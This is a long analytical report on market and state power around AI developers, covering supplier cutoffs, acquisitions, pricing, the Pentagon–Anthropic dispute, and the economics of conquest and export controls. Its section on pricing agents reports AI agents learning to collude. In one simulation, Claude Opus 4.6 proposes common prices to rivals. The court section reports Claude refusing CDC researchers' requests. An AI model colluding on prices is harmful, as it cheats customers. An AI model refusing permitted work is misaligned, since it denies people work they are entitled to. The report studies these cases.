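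Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said he had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. He also said OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's traffic. Developers could have kept using those models through their own accounts, and Anthropic promised Cursor more capacity for Claude on the day OpenAI announced it would end Cursor's access.

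The cutoff never happened. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that OpenAI extended the deadline in November and that the two companies announced a new agreement on 2 December. Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, got OpenAI's newest models, and OpenAI got stronger protections over how SpaceX could use the models and their outputs.

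This looks like hard bargaining. OpenAI used a right that Cursor had accepted in its contract, and it had plausible reason to fear distillation. It could hardly have destroyed a rival by withdrawing 5% of its traffic, and the final agreement addressed OpenAI's complaint. The same threat would be much more dangerous to a business that depended on one supplier.

Anthropic had used similar tactics. According to AI Central, Anthropic restricted the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI might buy the company. Two months later it cut off OpenAI's access, after finding that OpenAI employees had used Claude for internal comparisons before a major launch. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its models to build competing AI systems, but almost any software company could become a competitor as AI developers move into new products.

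Existing law offers such customers little help. The European Union has rules that help customers switch cloud providers, but Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that they don't protect a customer whose provider ends the service. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) argue in *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners* that control of this infrastructure will determine whether a few large companies or new entrepreneurs build the applications of the future. A duty to serve every customer on equal terms would protect the entrepreneurs, but it would make it harder for developers to refuse customers they have good reason to distrust.

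### Buying what rivals depend on

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reports that the site hosts over three million models and that 18 million developers use it. Rival chipmakers use it to test their chips and attract customers. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, has promised that Hugging Face will keep supporting other companies' chips and that nobody will need Nvidia's chips to use it.

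Nvidia could keep that promise and still disadvantage rival chipmakers, for instance by making models run best on its own chips. It has a strong incentive to do so, because its quarterly revenue is above $100 billion. A 1% increase in sales would bring in at least $4 billion a year, and a little over three years of that would equal the price of Hugging Face. But developers could move to another site if Nvidia favoured its own chips too openly, since the models are easy to copy.

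The US Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The questions may never lead to a case. The deal should close in the first half of 2027.

The department is also investigating how Nvidia sells its chips. Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* reports that officials have explored whether Nvidia unfairly offered more AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and its processors based on technology from the start-up Groq. Nobody has proved this, but if true, it would be a clearer abuse of a dominant position than anything in the Cursor dispute, because a company that can't get enough chips elsewhere can't realistically refuse to buy the other products.

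### Selling below cost

A rich company could sell below cost until its rivals gave up, then raise its prices. American courts treat selling below cost as illegal only if the company had a realistic prospect of recovering its losses.

AI companies have spent more than they earned. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs fell from 201% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% in the first half of 2026, The Indian Express reports. It made its first operating profit, of almost $1 billion, in the second quarter of 2026. Its net loss for that half-year was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of this came from accounting rules that treat a rise in the value of investors' convertible notes as a loss.

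These figures fit ordinary investment better than predatory pricing. Computing costs include training future models, so a company can lose money overall while making a profit on every answer it sells. Some individual products probably do sell below cost. Altman said in January 2025 that OpenAI was losing money on its $200-a-month subscription because people used it more than he had expected, which seems more like a mistake than predatory pricing.

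A company using predatory pricing would also struggle to recover its losses while customers could switch to a cheap open-weight model. Recovery would be easier if customers became locked in, and companies with large profits from search or advertising could afford to wait for that. Customers would then lose much of what they save now to higher prices later.

### Pricing agents that learn to collude

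AI could also hurt customers by making companies compete less. A petrol station that undercuts a cartel gains customers only until its rivals notice. If they check its prices once a week, it can profit for a week, but software that checks every few minutes can respond before it gains much. Quick detection therefore makes a cartel easier to maintain, as it would a safety agreement.

In an experiment published in 2020, Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello let two simple learning programs sell competing products in a simulated market. Each program could see the previous round's prices and chose one of 15 prices to maximise its own profit. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they couldn't exchange messages. With a production cost of 1, the competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. The programs eventually earned about 85% of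 the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought. With four sellers, the figure fell to 56%.

The researchers then forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its own price in the next round, and both gradually returned to the old level. This resembles the punishment that holds a human cartel together.

The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this. At one price change an hour, 500,000 rounds would take 57 years, although a company could train its program in a simulation first. Other economists questioned whether the programs had learned to collude. Ibrahim Abada, Xavier Lambin and Nikolay Tchakarov argued that high prices can result from programs that stop experimenting too early. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that prices fell to roughly competitive levels if the programs also learned from what they would have earned at other prices.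 Simple programs may therefore collude largely because of how their designers built them.

Language models remove the long delay. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4 set prices in a similar market and found that two agents reached prices well above the competitive level within 300 rounds. The wording of their instructions strongly affected the prices. Agents told to avoid anything that undermined long-run profit charged more than agents reminded that lower prices usually increase sales, though both groups charged more than competitive sellers would. A seller could give the first instruction without intending to collude. In their written plans, the agents often mentioned wanting to avoid a price war.

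More capable models may also make explicit agreements. In February 2026 the start-up Andon Labs described a simulation in which AI models ran competing vending machines and were told to do whatever it took to maximise their bank balance. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its competitors and described the result as a success when they raised theirs. A company whose agent did this in a real market could face prosecution, with the agent's messages as strong evidence.

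The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied places with only two stations and found that margins rose by over a quarter when both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. The increase took about a year to appear, which suggests the programs had to learn. But the economists had to infer which stations used the software from sudden changes in how they set prices, so they may have misclassified some.

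American law handles learned collusion badly because it generally forbids agreements to fix prices but allows companies to follow each other's prices independently. The Justice Department had an easier case against RealPage, whose software used competing landlords' confidential data to recommend rents to them. RealPage settled in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to restrict its use of recent private data. That restriction would not affect programs that use only public prices. A 2024 paper by Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran and colleagues shows that prices can settle near the monopoly level even when neither program threatens to punish the other, so a regulator that looked for threats would miss this kind of overpricing.

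Customers will have AI agents too. If these agents compare every shop's prices before each purchase, undercutting becomes more rewarding, because a shop that cuts its price can win many customers before rivals respond. This effect is strongest in markets with many sellers, and would be weaker for companies buying access to the best AI models, since they have only a few suppliers to compare. Furman notes that many of OpenAI's competitors matched its $20 monthly subscription and that the price hasn't changed in three years. He thinks they compete fiercely on quality, and the rapid improvement of the models supports this view. If that improvement slowed and the price stayed at $20, the matching prices would look much more like collusion.

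## The contest for power between governments and AI companies

Governments can take AI companies to court for colluding and stop buying from suppliers they distrust. The companies can refuse to sell to governments, or sell only on conditions. These disputes matter for predation because a government that commands the best AI could use it to exploit its citizens, and a company that no government can restrain could do the same to its customers.

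### What each side can withhold

Frontier developers own models that governments want, employ the people who understand them, and control much of the computing power needed to run them. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), a paper published by OpenAI, argues that officials need technical information from AI laboratories just as Cold War strategists needed it from nuclear scientists. OpenAI benefits if officials believe this, but it is probably true. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) notes that the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a budget of $10 million, which is less than a senior researcher can earn at a top laboratory. Governments are also in a weaker position than in the 1940s, when the United States owned the bombs its scientists designed.

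Governments can withhold contracts, export licences and permits for the power stations that data centres need. They also make the laws that protect a company's trade secrets, and their police can enter its offices. However, a government that seized a laboratory would still need the researchers' cooperation to use their expertise.

### The obsolescing bargain

In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described how a foreign company's leverage over a government can disappear once the company has invested. A mining company that hasn't yet dug a mine can go elsewhere, so the government offers it low taxes. Once the mine is running, the company can't take it away, and the government can demand more. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. Also in 1971, Chile nationalised its large American-owned copper mines and at first offered no compensation for the three biggest.

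Data centres fit the theory only partly, because their chips wear out or become outdated quickly. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion, including $6 billion for chips that last five years, and earns $3 billion a year after running costs. If we ignore interest and the building's later value, the centre earns $15 billion over the life of the chips. Before construction, the government can demand at most $5 billion of that in tax without driving the company away. Once the centre is running, it can take up to $9 billion before the company would do better to move the chips abroad. If it bans the company from moving them, it can take almost all of the $15 billion.

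But the government can do this only once. After five years the company has to decide whether to spend another $6 billion on chips there, and it won't if it expects the same treatment. A copper mine can run for decades without a decision like that. Stephen Kobrin found in a 1987 study that American manufacturers in developing countries generally did not lose leverage as mining companies had, particularly where technology kept changing.

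A developer keeps more bargaining power through its expertise in building models than through its data centres. A model it has already handed over is like a finished mine, in that the customer may be able to keep using it after a dispute. But the model will be out of date within months, and only the developer's staff can build the next one.

Vernon was writing about foreign governments, but a company's home government has more power over it. The US government can stop an American developer from selling its newest models abroad. According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, the Commerce Department reportedly imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June 2026, and lifted them 18 days later. A developer could threaten to leave the country, but most of its researchers, investors and computing power would be hard to move.

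### What the Pentagon demanded of Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The facts of the dispute that followed come mainly from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

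In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction on military use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that the lawmakers who wrote surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

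On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private companies to meet defence needs, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The two threats make more sense as ways to pressure Anthropic than as judgements about security, because Claude cannot be both too dangerous to use and too important to lose.

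Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

This second ban was much more dangerous to Anthropic than losing the contract. The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.5% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in early 2026. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military, and Anthropic could hardly have trained or run its models without their computing power.

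On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The next morning his chief negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement.

### The Pentagon's reasons

The Pentagon argued that a private company should not be able to veto lawful military operations. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him that officers would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that media accounts Anthropic submitted to the court identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Before the ban, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

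In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon's position, arguing that a supplier of essential AI creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, even if the supplier's limits are sensible, but a poor reason to stop an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude in its civilian business.

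### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one of the designations and the broader bans. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. This designation was made under a law about an "adversary" who might sabotage military systems, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Lin emphasised that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

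On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation is based on a 2018 supply chain security law that covers "any person" who might manipulate how a product works. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, even with "noble intentions", as RedState quotes him.

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that a refusal during an operation could cost lives. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent. The evidence about refusals is weaker than it sounds, because the CDC had been using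 the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Still, no developer can rule out that a model will refuse an order at a critical moment.

The majority's interpretation gives the Pentagon a lot of discretion. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the Pentagon could probably exclude any of them on the same grounds. A law offers companies little protection if it could apply to all of them but officials use it only against one that has annoyed them.

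On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant the request (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic's products out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, but it can't stop those contractors from using Claude in their work for other customers.

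### Was it predation?

Segal read the designation as an attempt to punish Anthropic, and the evidence in the California case mostly supports him. Hegseth threatened to damage Anthropic's business with other customers to obtain a contract term the company had refused. He did not apply a general rule announced beforehand, and he gave the company no hearing. Under the definitions used here, the bans of 27 February were attempted predation, and the government wanted to take Anthropic's control over how customers use its product.

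The narrower order that remains is closer to hard bargaining, since any customer may decide what it wants in its own supply chain. It would look more like predation if the Pentagon used the order to make contractors stop using Claude altogether.

Anthropic kept its limits but lost the Pentagon as a willing customer. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the company was still "definitely" a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon did not use Claude for war activities, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The day before, Anthropic's shares had closed their first day of trading 17% above the offer price, valuing the company at nearly $2 trillion.

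The Pentagon had other suppliers. By 1 May it had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in its classified systems, Harris and Cho report. Competition between developers therefore weakens each one's position in disputes with the government, although employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

But Anthropic regained some leverage as soon as it had a better model. In April it announced Mythos, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and within weeks senior White House officials were discussing how to work with the company. The government could more easily give up the Claude models it already had than go without the next one, which fits the idea of the obsolescing bargain.

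### Shares, promises and investigations

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants that Intel had already been awarded but had not yet received. The government paid $20.47 a share when the market price was about $24.80, so in total it paid roughly $1.9 billion below the market price. Two weeks before the deal, Trump had called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his links to Chinese companies.

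In return, Intel received the money sooner and no longer had to meet many of the grants' conditions. Intel bargained, but under a threat that makes its consent doubtful. The discount looks predatory to the extent that Intel accepted it to protect Tan or to get money it was already due. Like the share of Nvidia's chip sales that Washington negotiated that summer, the terms came from a deal with one company instead of a general rule.

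The White House accord of 29 September 2026 was milder. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Nobody can enforce these promises in court, so the accord is bargaining rather than regulation. The companies may have hoped to avoid stricter laws, while Trump could claim to have acted on safety without new legislation. Anthropic signed four days after losing its appeal, when it had good reason to want a better relationship with the White House. Calling the accord predation would be an exaggeration, because unenforceable promises take little from the companies.

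The next day an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. This is regulation as long as the commission applies the same laws to all of them. An investigation can also be a threat, because it is expensive and can last for years. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the commission's two Democratic members, which makes it easier to use its powers for political ends. If the commission stopped investigating companies that pleased the president and kept pursuing the others, the inquiry would start to resemble extortion.

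The European Commission's powers over AI developers are the clearest case of regulation. The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, began to apply in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion if its third-quarter revenue were annualized. The rules are general, developers had time to prepare, and they can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

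The Commission's power depends on developers wanting European customers. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its new models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. Europe has few strong developers of its own, so if several American companies did the same, European businesses would suffer and might press the Commission to give way.

### Will companies rival states or serve them?

Segal argues that technology companies' power is becoming comparable to that of countries in some respects. Companies could set technical and safety standards before governments do, which would limit what governments can later require. He thinks companies that achieved superintelligence could launch cyberattacks, influence politics or build new weapons to seize power. But he says the Communist Party firmly controls China's AI companies, and he leaves open who will govern AI elsewhere.

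The opposite forecast is that states will absorb the companies or give them orders. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the American government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because it would not leave such a powerful weapon to a start-up. China shows how much control a state can have over companies. In November 2020, two days before the financial company Ant Group was due to list, Chinese regulators stopped it from selling about $34 billion of shares, after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them. In the United States, by contrast, Anthropic was able to go public while still suing the Pentagon.

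Both forecasts could come true, one after the other. In the early nineteenth century Britain's East India Company ruled much of India and had an army of about 260,000 men, roughly twice the size of Britain's own. Parliament gradually tightened its control over the company, and after the rebellion of 1857 the British state took over its territories and army. The company depended on a charter from Parliament, much as AI companies depend on permits and export licences. But Britain took most of a century to gain full control, and the people the company ruled suffered greatly in the meantime.

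Ferguson, by contrast, argues that AI companies would have less need for "mafia-like behavior" if the United States and China competed less. His paper, published by the Hoover Institution in June 2026, compares the leading American developers to the five Mafia families in *The Godfather*, whom the FBI could not restrain in the 1950s. He does not excuse the companies' conduct, and he wants a binding agreement to stop them releasing ever more advanced models to the public.

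Superpower rivalry probably helps companies resist regulation, since they can say that any delay would benefit China. But they would have plenty of reasons to compete for customers without that rivalry. Ferguson also underestimates what a government can do to a company it dislikes. Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from its banks and suppliers in an afternoon, which the FBI of the 1950s never tried to do to a Mafia family.

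Rivalry between states can strengthen governments too. In April, during the war with Iran, the appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's order while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering with military supply during a conflict. They would presumably defer to the government more in a longer or more dangerous war. Rivalry with China is therefore at least as likely to lead to state control of AI companies as to leave them free.

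Better evidence on which forecast is right would come from disputes in which a company refuses to supply something a government badly wants and no competitor will supply it. The first forecast would gain support if the government backed down or changed its laws to suit the company, and the second if it took over the company's management or compelled its staff to work. The Anthropic dispute was a weak test because the Pentagon could buy from other companies. Spending figures won't settle the question, because a government can still control a rich company.

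It would also help to know who can use the most capable models before release. Governments would be losing control if developers kept much better models for themselves and officials lacked the skill to test them. They would be gaining control if developers had to give the government new models before using them internally, and government staff could run those models without the developers' help.

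The American government currently seems to have more power than any single AI company, though not enough to make it accept every demand. Smaller countries are in a much weaker position, because they can't arrest a foreign developer's executives and may face the company and its home government together. If Washington ordered an American developer to cut off a foreign customer, the company might have little choice but to obey.

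## Whether AI makes conquest and economic coercion pay

A government that controls the supply of AI, chips or minerals may be able to extract money or concessions from another country without invading it. Rich countries have rarely invaded each other since 1945, and a common explanation is that a conqueror gains little from a modern economy unless its people work willingly. If AI could do that work, both invasion and economic threats might become more rewarding.

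### Could conquerors profit from an industrial economy?

Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, argued that a ruthless occupier could profit from occupying a modern country. Many scholars had assumed that nationalist workers would strike and sabotage their factories, but city dwellers grow no food of their own, so an occupier can make them choose between working and starving. Liberman examined German occupations in both world wars, the Allied occupation of the Ruhr in the 1920s, Japan's empire and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. The economists Filippo Occhino, Kim Oosterlinck and Eugene White later estimated that France's payments to Germany exceeded half of French output in 1943.

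Liberman did not count the cost of winning the war or the response of other states, and he accepted that these usually make conquest unprofitable. A critical review, Times Higher Education's *Vassals can be good for you*, stresses how large both were. Japan's expansion into Southeast Asia led to war with the much stronger United States, and Soviet domination of Eastern Europe led to the creation of NATO.

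Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, also doubted Liberman's evidence. Liberman studied only countries that had been conquered, which may also be the easiest to exploit. Germany defeated France in six weeks and then controlled it fairly easily, but Britain might have resisted an occupation as hard as it resisted invasion. The Soviet empire, the only case after 1945, seems to have lost money. A 1988 report that shocked the Soviet premier put the yearly subsidy to Eastern Europe at $17 billion.

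Brooks argued that rich countries had become less worth conquering even if nobody resisted. Skilled people can leave, and those who stay are hard to supervise, because a manager can't easily tell whether an engineer is thinking about a problem or avoiding it. Investors won't fund risky ideas under a ruler who might confiscate the results. Production also crosses borders, so an invader who captures a gearbox factory still needs engines and body panels from other countries, and the factory's foreign customers will look for a safer supplier.

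These arguments are more convincing for long occupations than for quick plunder, since a conqueror who needs steel for next year's war cares little about innovation ten years later. They are also mostly deduction, because Brooks had no case of a conquered knowledge-based economy to test them on.

Coe and Markowitz (2021), in *Crude Calculations*, attributed the decline of conquest to rising productivity. A more productive country needs fewer soldiers to win, but each soldier could produce more as a civilian. Suppose an invasion takes 500,000 soldiers who could each produce $50,000 a year as civilians, so it costs $25 billion a year in lost output. If military productivity doubles and civilian productivity quadruples, the invasion takes only 250,000 soldiers, but each could produce $200,000 a year as a civilian, so the cost rises to $50 billion. If military productivity quadruples and civilian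 productivity doubles, the cost falls to $12.5 billion. Coe and Markowitz found that most investment in innovation since at least 1950 had gone into civilian technology. They also estimated what the United States and Iraq could gain by seizing the Persian Gulf's oil and gas, and concluded that higher productivity makes such a conquest less profitable.

The same logic would apply to an army of robots, because robots can't build houses while they are fighting. The profitability of conquest depends on whether AI improves weapons faster than it improves everything else.

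### What happens when machines do the work

If a conqueror's machines could run a captured economy without its people, most of what Brooks says about skilled workers would no longer matter. But software is even easier to remove than people. When Iraqi troops searched the computers of Kuwait City's banks in 1990, they found that the banks had already transferred the money abroad. A developer could send its models abroad or erase them just as fast. A state with machines good enough to run another country's factories could also build factories at home, so it would mainly want what it could not build, such as land and minerals.

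The conquered people would probably fare worse. An occupier that expected no useful work from them would also expect no future taxes, so it would have less reason to spare them and might expel them.

Suppose instead that people still work but machines police them. A common rule of thumb among military planners is 20 soldiers or police officers for every 1,000 inhabitants, or about 460,000 for a population the size of Taiwan's. At $50,000 a year each, they would cost $23 billion a year. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that their $100,000 robot would cost about $25,000 a year to run. If each robot could do a soldier's job and work five times as many hours, 92,000 would be enough. They would cost $9.2 billion to buy and $2.3 billion a year to run.

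The saving would be less than 3% of Taiwan's output, so cheaper policing would rarely turn a loss into a profit for an army with low wages, but it would matter much more for an expensive army. The United States spent roughly $1 million a year on each soldier in Afghanistan, and at that rate occupying Taiwan would cost $460 billion a year, about half of what Taiwan produces. Liberman thought that surveillance technology helped occupiers more than it helped resistance movements, and AI can search recordings that police never had time to watch. But resistance movements can use machines too. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a swarm of drones is currently much cheaper to build than to defend against, and an occupier's robots and power lines would be easy targets.

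A shift in value towards land and minerals favours conquest most clearly, because nobody can destroy a copper deposit or move it abroad. *Productive Pacifists* (Markowitz, Mulesky and colleagues, 2020) links the decline of conquest for profit to the rise of states that live from production instead of land rents. If AI made labour cheap and land scarce, more states could again live from land rents. The case of energy is less clear. Oil lies in a few places, which makes it worth fighting over, but a state that relies on solar power can usually build more panels on its own territory.

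### Taiwan's chip plants

Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, mostly at one company, TSMC. An invader would be unlikely to capture TSMC's plants in working order. The machines that print the finest circuits come only from the Dutch company ASML, and the plants also need Japanese chemicals, American software and an uninterrupted power supply. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable the machines remotely if China invaded. In 2021, the American strategists Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy the plants, so that China would gain less by invading.

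AI would have to be extremely capable to change this. China would need AI that could repair and eventually replace the Dutch machines, and with such AI it could make advanced chips at home.

But a state can also gain from destroying something it can't capture. Suppose Taiwan's chip plants are worth 100 a year to the United States and 60 to China, so that destroying them would hurt both countries badly. If American export controls cut China's benefit to 10, a war that destroyed the plants would deprive China of only 10 but the United States of 100. The controls therefore weaken one of China's reasons not to attack, though it would still risk losing much of its other trade. China's claim to Taiwan is much older than the chip industry, so the plants are not its main reason for wanting the island.

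A blockade might be a more useful threat than an invasion. Taiwan imports more than 95% of its energy, so China could shut down the island's chip plants without damaging them and demand political concessions before letting fuel through.

### Would trade and investment still discourage war?

In 1910 the British writer Norman Angell argued that conquest was no longer profitable because trade and finance had tied rich countries too closely together. The First World War began four years later. Angell had not claimed that war was impossible, but critics have asked ever since how much economic ties help prevent war.

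The political scientist Erik Gartzke revived the argument in *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), with more emphasis on development and capital markets. As countries grow richer, they find it cheaper to buy goods than to seize the land that produces them. Open capital markets also help governments settle disputes without fighting. If a leader threatens war and investors start to withdraw their money, his country's losses make the threat more believable, so his opponent can give way before fighting starts. Gartzke also thought that states with similar foreign policy goals had less to fight about. Once he accounted for these factors, democracy no longer seemed to explain peace between states.

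Allan Dafoe replied in 2011 that this last result came from problems in Gartzke's statistical models, and that democracies do appear to fight each other less. His criticism supports a role for democracy but does not show that markets have no effect. Dale Copeland's objection is more important for AI. He argues that trade discourages war only while states expect the trade to continue. The United States supplied most of Japan's oil until it cut off exports in the summer of 1941, and Japan attacked that December. Some leaders also accept the economic losses that war brings. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 although it sold most of its exported gas to Europe and held about $300 billion of reserves that Western governments could freeze, which they did after the invasion.

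AI-driven self-sufficiency would weaken the economic case for peace. If a war would cost a country 10% of its income in lost trade, only a large prize could justify it. If robots could make most of what the country imports at home, and the loss fell to 3%, a smaller prize could justify the war. But self-sufficiency would remove the fear of losing oil that drove Japan to war, since a country that needs no foreign oil has no reason to seize any. Self-sufficiency would probably make war more likely where leaders want territory for its own sake, and less likely where they mainly fear losing supplies.

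Countries are still far from self-sufficient, and for now AI makes them more dependent on each other. Making advanced chips requires suppliers on three continents. AI companies' construction spending has outgrown their income, so they also need outside investors. A war scare that frightened investors would slow these companies down.

### Using a chokepoint

States can also use dependence to threaten each other. In a 2019 paper, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman called this weaponized interdependence. Global networks tend to run through a few hubs because people join the networks that others already use. Each bank, for example, wants to join the payment system that other banks use. A state with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

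The United States has done both with SWIFT, the Belgium-based system that banks use to send payment instructions. After the attacks of September 2001, it obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

A chokepoint works only if the state can make companies obey and the target has no alternative. Using it also gives customers a reason to find other suppliers, though this can take years. During a dispute in 2010, China restricted exports to Japan of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Japan then helped an Australian producer expand, and over about a decade China's share of Japan's supply fell from around 90% to around 60%.

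### Chips against rare earths

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. The rules covered many chips that foreign companies made with American technology, so Washington could control sales from factories abroad. When the Biden administration expanded the restrictions in December 2024, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in semiconductors and weapons. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) says observers widely saw the ban as retaliation.

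China's first controls on rare earths followed in April 2025, after Trump's new tariffs rather than another chip rule. They required licences to export seven of the metals. China's strength lies mainly in refining. It mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 but refined 91%, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). A new mine elsewhere therefore doesn't end dependence on China if the ore still has to be refined there.

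In October 2025 China adopted the American method of controlling trade between other countries. Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025) describes a rule under which foreign companies would have needed Beijing's permission to export products containing Chinese rare earths from third countries. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025) puts the threshold at 0.1% of a product's value, so a $1,000 device containing $1 of rare earths would have required permission. Trump threatened a 100% tariff and a ban on exports of critical software.

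Neither side carried out its threat in full. Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of that month. China suspended the October rules for a year but kept the April licences. Washington suspended a recent rule that had extended its export blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies. That concession is good evidence that China's threat at least partly worked.

In November 2026 China extended the pause on the October rules until 10 January 2027 and the pause on its gallium, germanium and antimony ban until 27 January. It continued to forbid exports for American military use. Channel 24's *Торгова війна на паузі* (2026) reports that rare-earth exports to the United States in the first half of 2026 were still about 20% below their 2022–2024 average. Short extensions suit a state that wants to maintain a threat, because factories can keep working while their governments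 worry that the restrictions will return in January.

Washington tightened its own controls during the truce. The rule of 16 November followed Nvidia's disputed sales of weaker chips to China. It requires data centres anywhere in the world to get a licence if they obtain advanced chips to rent to Chinese companies above a limit equal to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The Institute for Progress estimates that such rentals could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

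ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports that data centres must also identify the end users of their chips. The rule combines Farrell and Newman's two effects, since Washington learns who is using American chips before it decides whom to exclude.

NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole* reports that China's foreign ministry called this economic coercion and promised "necessary steps". Yet eight days after the rule appeared, China extended the pause on its minerals ban. The next day Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods. So in early December both governments were still threatening each other, but neither had completely cut off the other's most important supplies.

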